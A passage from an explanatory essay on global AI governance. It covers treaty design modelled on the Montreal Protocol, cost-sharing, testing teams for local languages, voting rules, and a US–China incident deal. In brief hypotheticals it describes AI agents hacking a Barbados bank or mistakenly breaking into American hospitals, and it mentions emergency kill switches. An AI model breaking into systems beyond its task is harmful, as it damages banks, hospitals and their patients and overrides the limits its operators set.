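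The ozone treaty worked much better. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals got ten extra years to phase them out. Rich countries later created a fund to pay the additional costs. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined.

Applied to AI, the principle might give countries different duties like these:

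| Country | Main duties | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has frontier developers** | Test dangerous models before release, report incidents, admit inspectors | At once | The country or its developers |
| **Has large data centres only** | Report very large training runs | Within a year or two | The country, with help if it is poor |
| **Mainly uses AI** | Report local accidents, test in local languages | After funding and training arrive | Mostly a common fund |

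Each country's duties would have to depend on the AI models and data centres it has, and change as those change. This would put China and the United States in the same category. A fixed list of "developing countries" could exempt China, which often negotiates alongside them at the UN but has several developers close to the frontier.

The weakest-link problem also limits differentiation, because a badly guarded frontier model is equally dangerous in a rich country and a poor one. Countries can have different deadlines and pay different shares, but the required safeguards on the most dangerous models have to be the same everywhere. A country could reasonably be given ten extra years to start auditing hiring software, but not to secure a model that could help someone make a virus.

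### Money, testers and votes

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and Camelli and de Mooij suggest a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But a voluntary fund would encourage free-riding. The ozone fund reduces this problem by assigning each rich country a share of the cost based on its contribution to the UN budget.

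The sums need not be large. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough for 25 small testing teams at $2 million each. The teams could test models in African languages and Caribbean creoles instead of repeating British or American work. The UN panel says that models still perform far worse in many of these languages, and can be less safe. People who speak them can find failures that a laboratory in London would miss, and the results would help every country where they are spoken.

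Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small a market to insist on this by itself, but fifteen Caribbean governments would have a better chance if they bought AI services together, which they could do without waiting for a treaty.

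Giving every country a meaningful vote is harder. An equal vote at ISO does little for a country that can't afford to send experts. The General Assembly also gives every state one vote, and it appointed the panel over the objection of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. A majority vote can appoint scientists, but it would be much less effective in making an American company delay a model.

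The ozone fund's voting rule is a useful compromise. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and when they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. An AI body could require support from most of the countries that host frontier developers and most of those that do not. Poor countries could then block a rule that made them pay the costs. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto.

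### Between an allied club and a world treaty

Allies could write a standard first and publish what any other country must do to join. The OECD did something similar with its non-binding principles on AI in 2019. Turobov (2026) notes in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the G20, which includes China and Russia, later endorsed them as a baseline. The principles were general and easy to accept, so a demanding safety standard would probably spread more slowly.

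An allied core would be easier to join if outsiders could comment on drafts and if admission depended on published tests. If members instead decided privately whom to trust, as American officials did when choosing their trusted partners in 2026, it would look like another exclusive circle. The African Union already refuses to be a mere "rule-taker", according to Turobov, and has called for global AI governance to reflect the views of the Global South, so an invitation to sign a finished text would not satisfy it.

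Turobov thinks standards may not need to be as uniform as negotiators assume. An analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including NATO, ASEAN and the African Union, found similar priorities on accountability, data protection and security. These shared priorities make functional equivalence promising for privacy or health software, but they are weak evidence that governments would accept the same limit on a frontier model.

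Rivals can also agree on a few narrow risks while competing over everything else. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding and banned simulated attacks on each other. Crews could see a breach for themselves, so neither side had to reveal its weapons or trust the other's inspectors. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although this would be far harder to check.

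AI accidents are a good subject for a similar agreement. If agents run by a Chinese company broke into American hospitals by mistake, Beijing would want Washington to know quickly that it was not an attack, and Washington would want help stopping the agents. The Center on International Cooperation reported in October that a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents now existed alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's work.

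Other countries do not automatically receive warnings under a deal between two governments. The same faulty agents might be running in Nairobi or São Paulo, where officials would learn of the danger only if one of the two governments told them. Guterres has asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and the UN could use a register to pass on the warnings without judging who was at fault.
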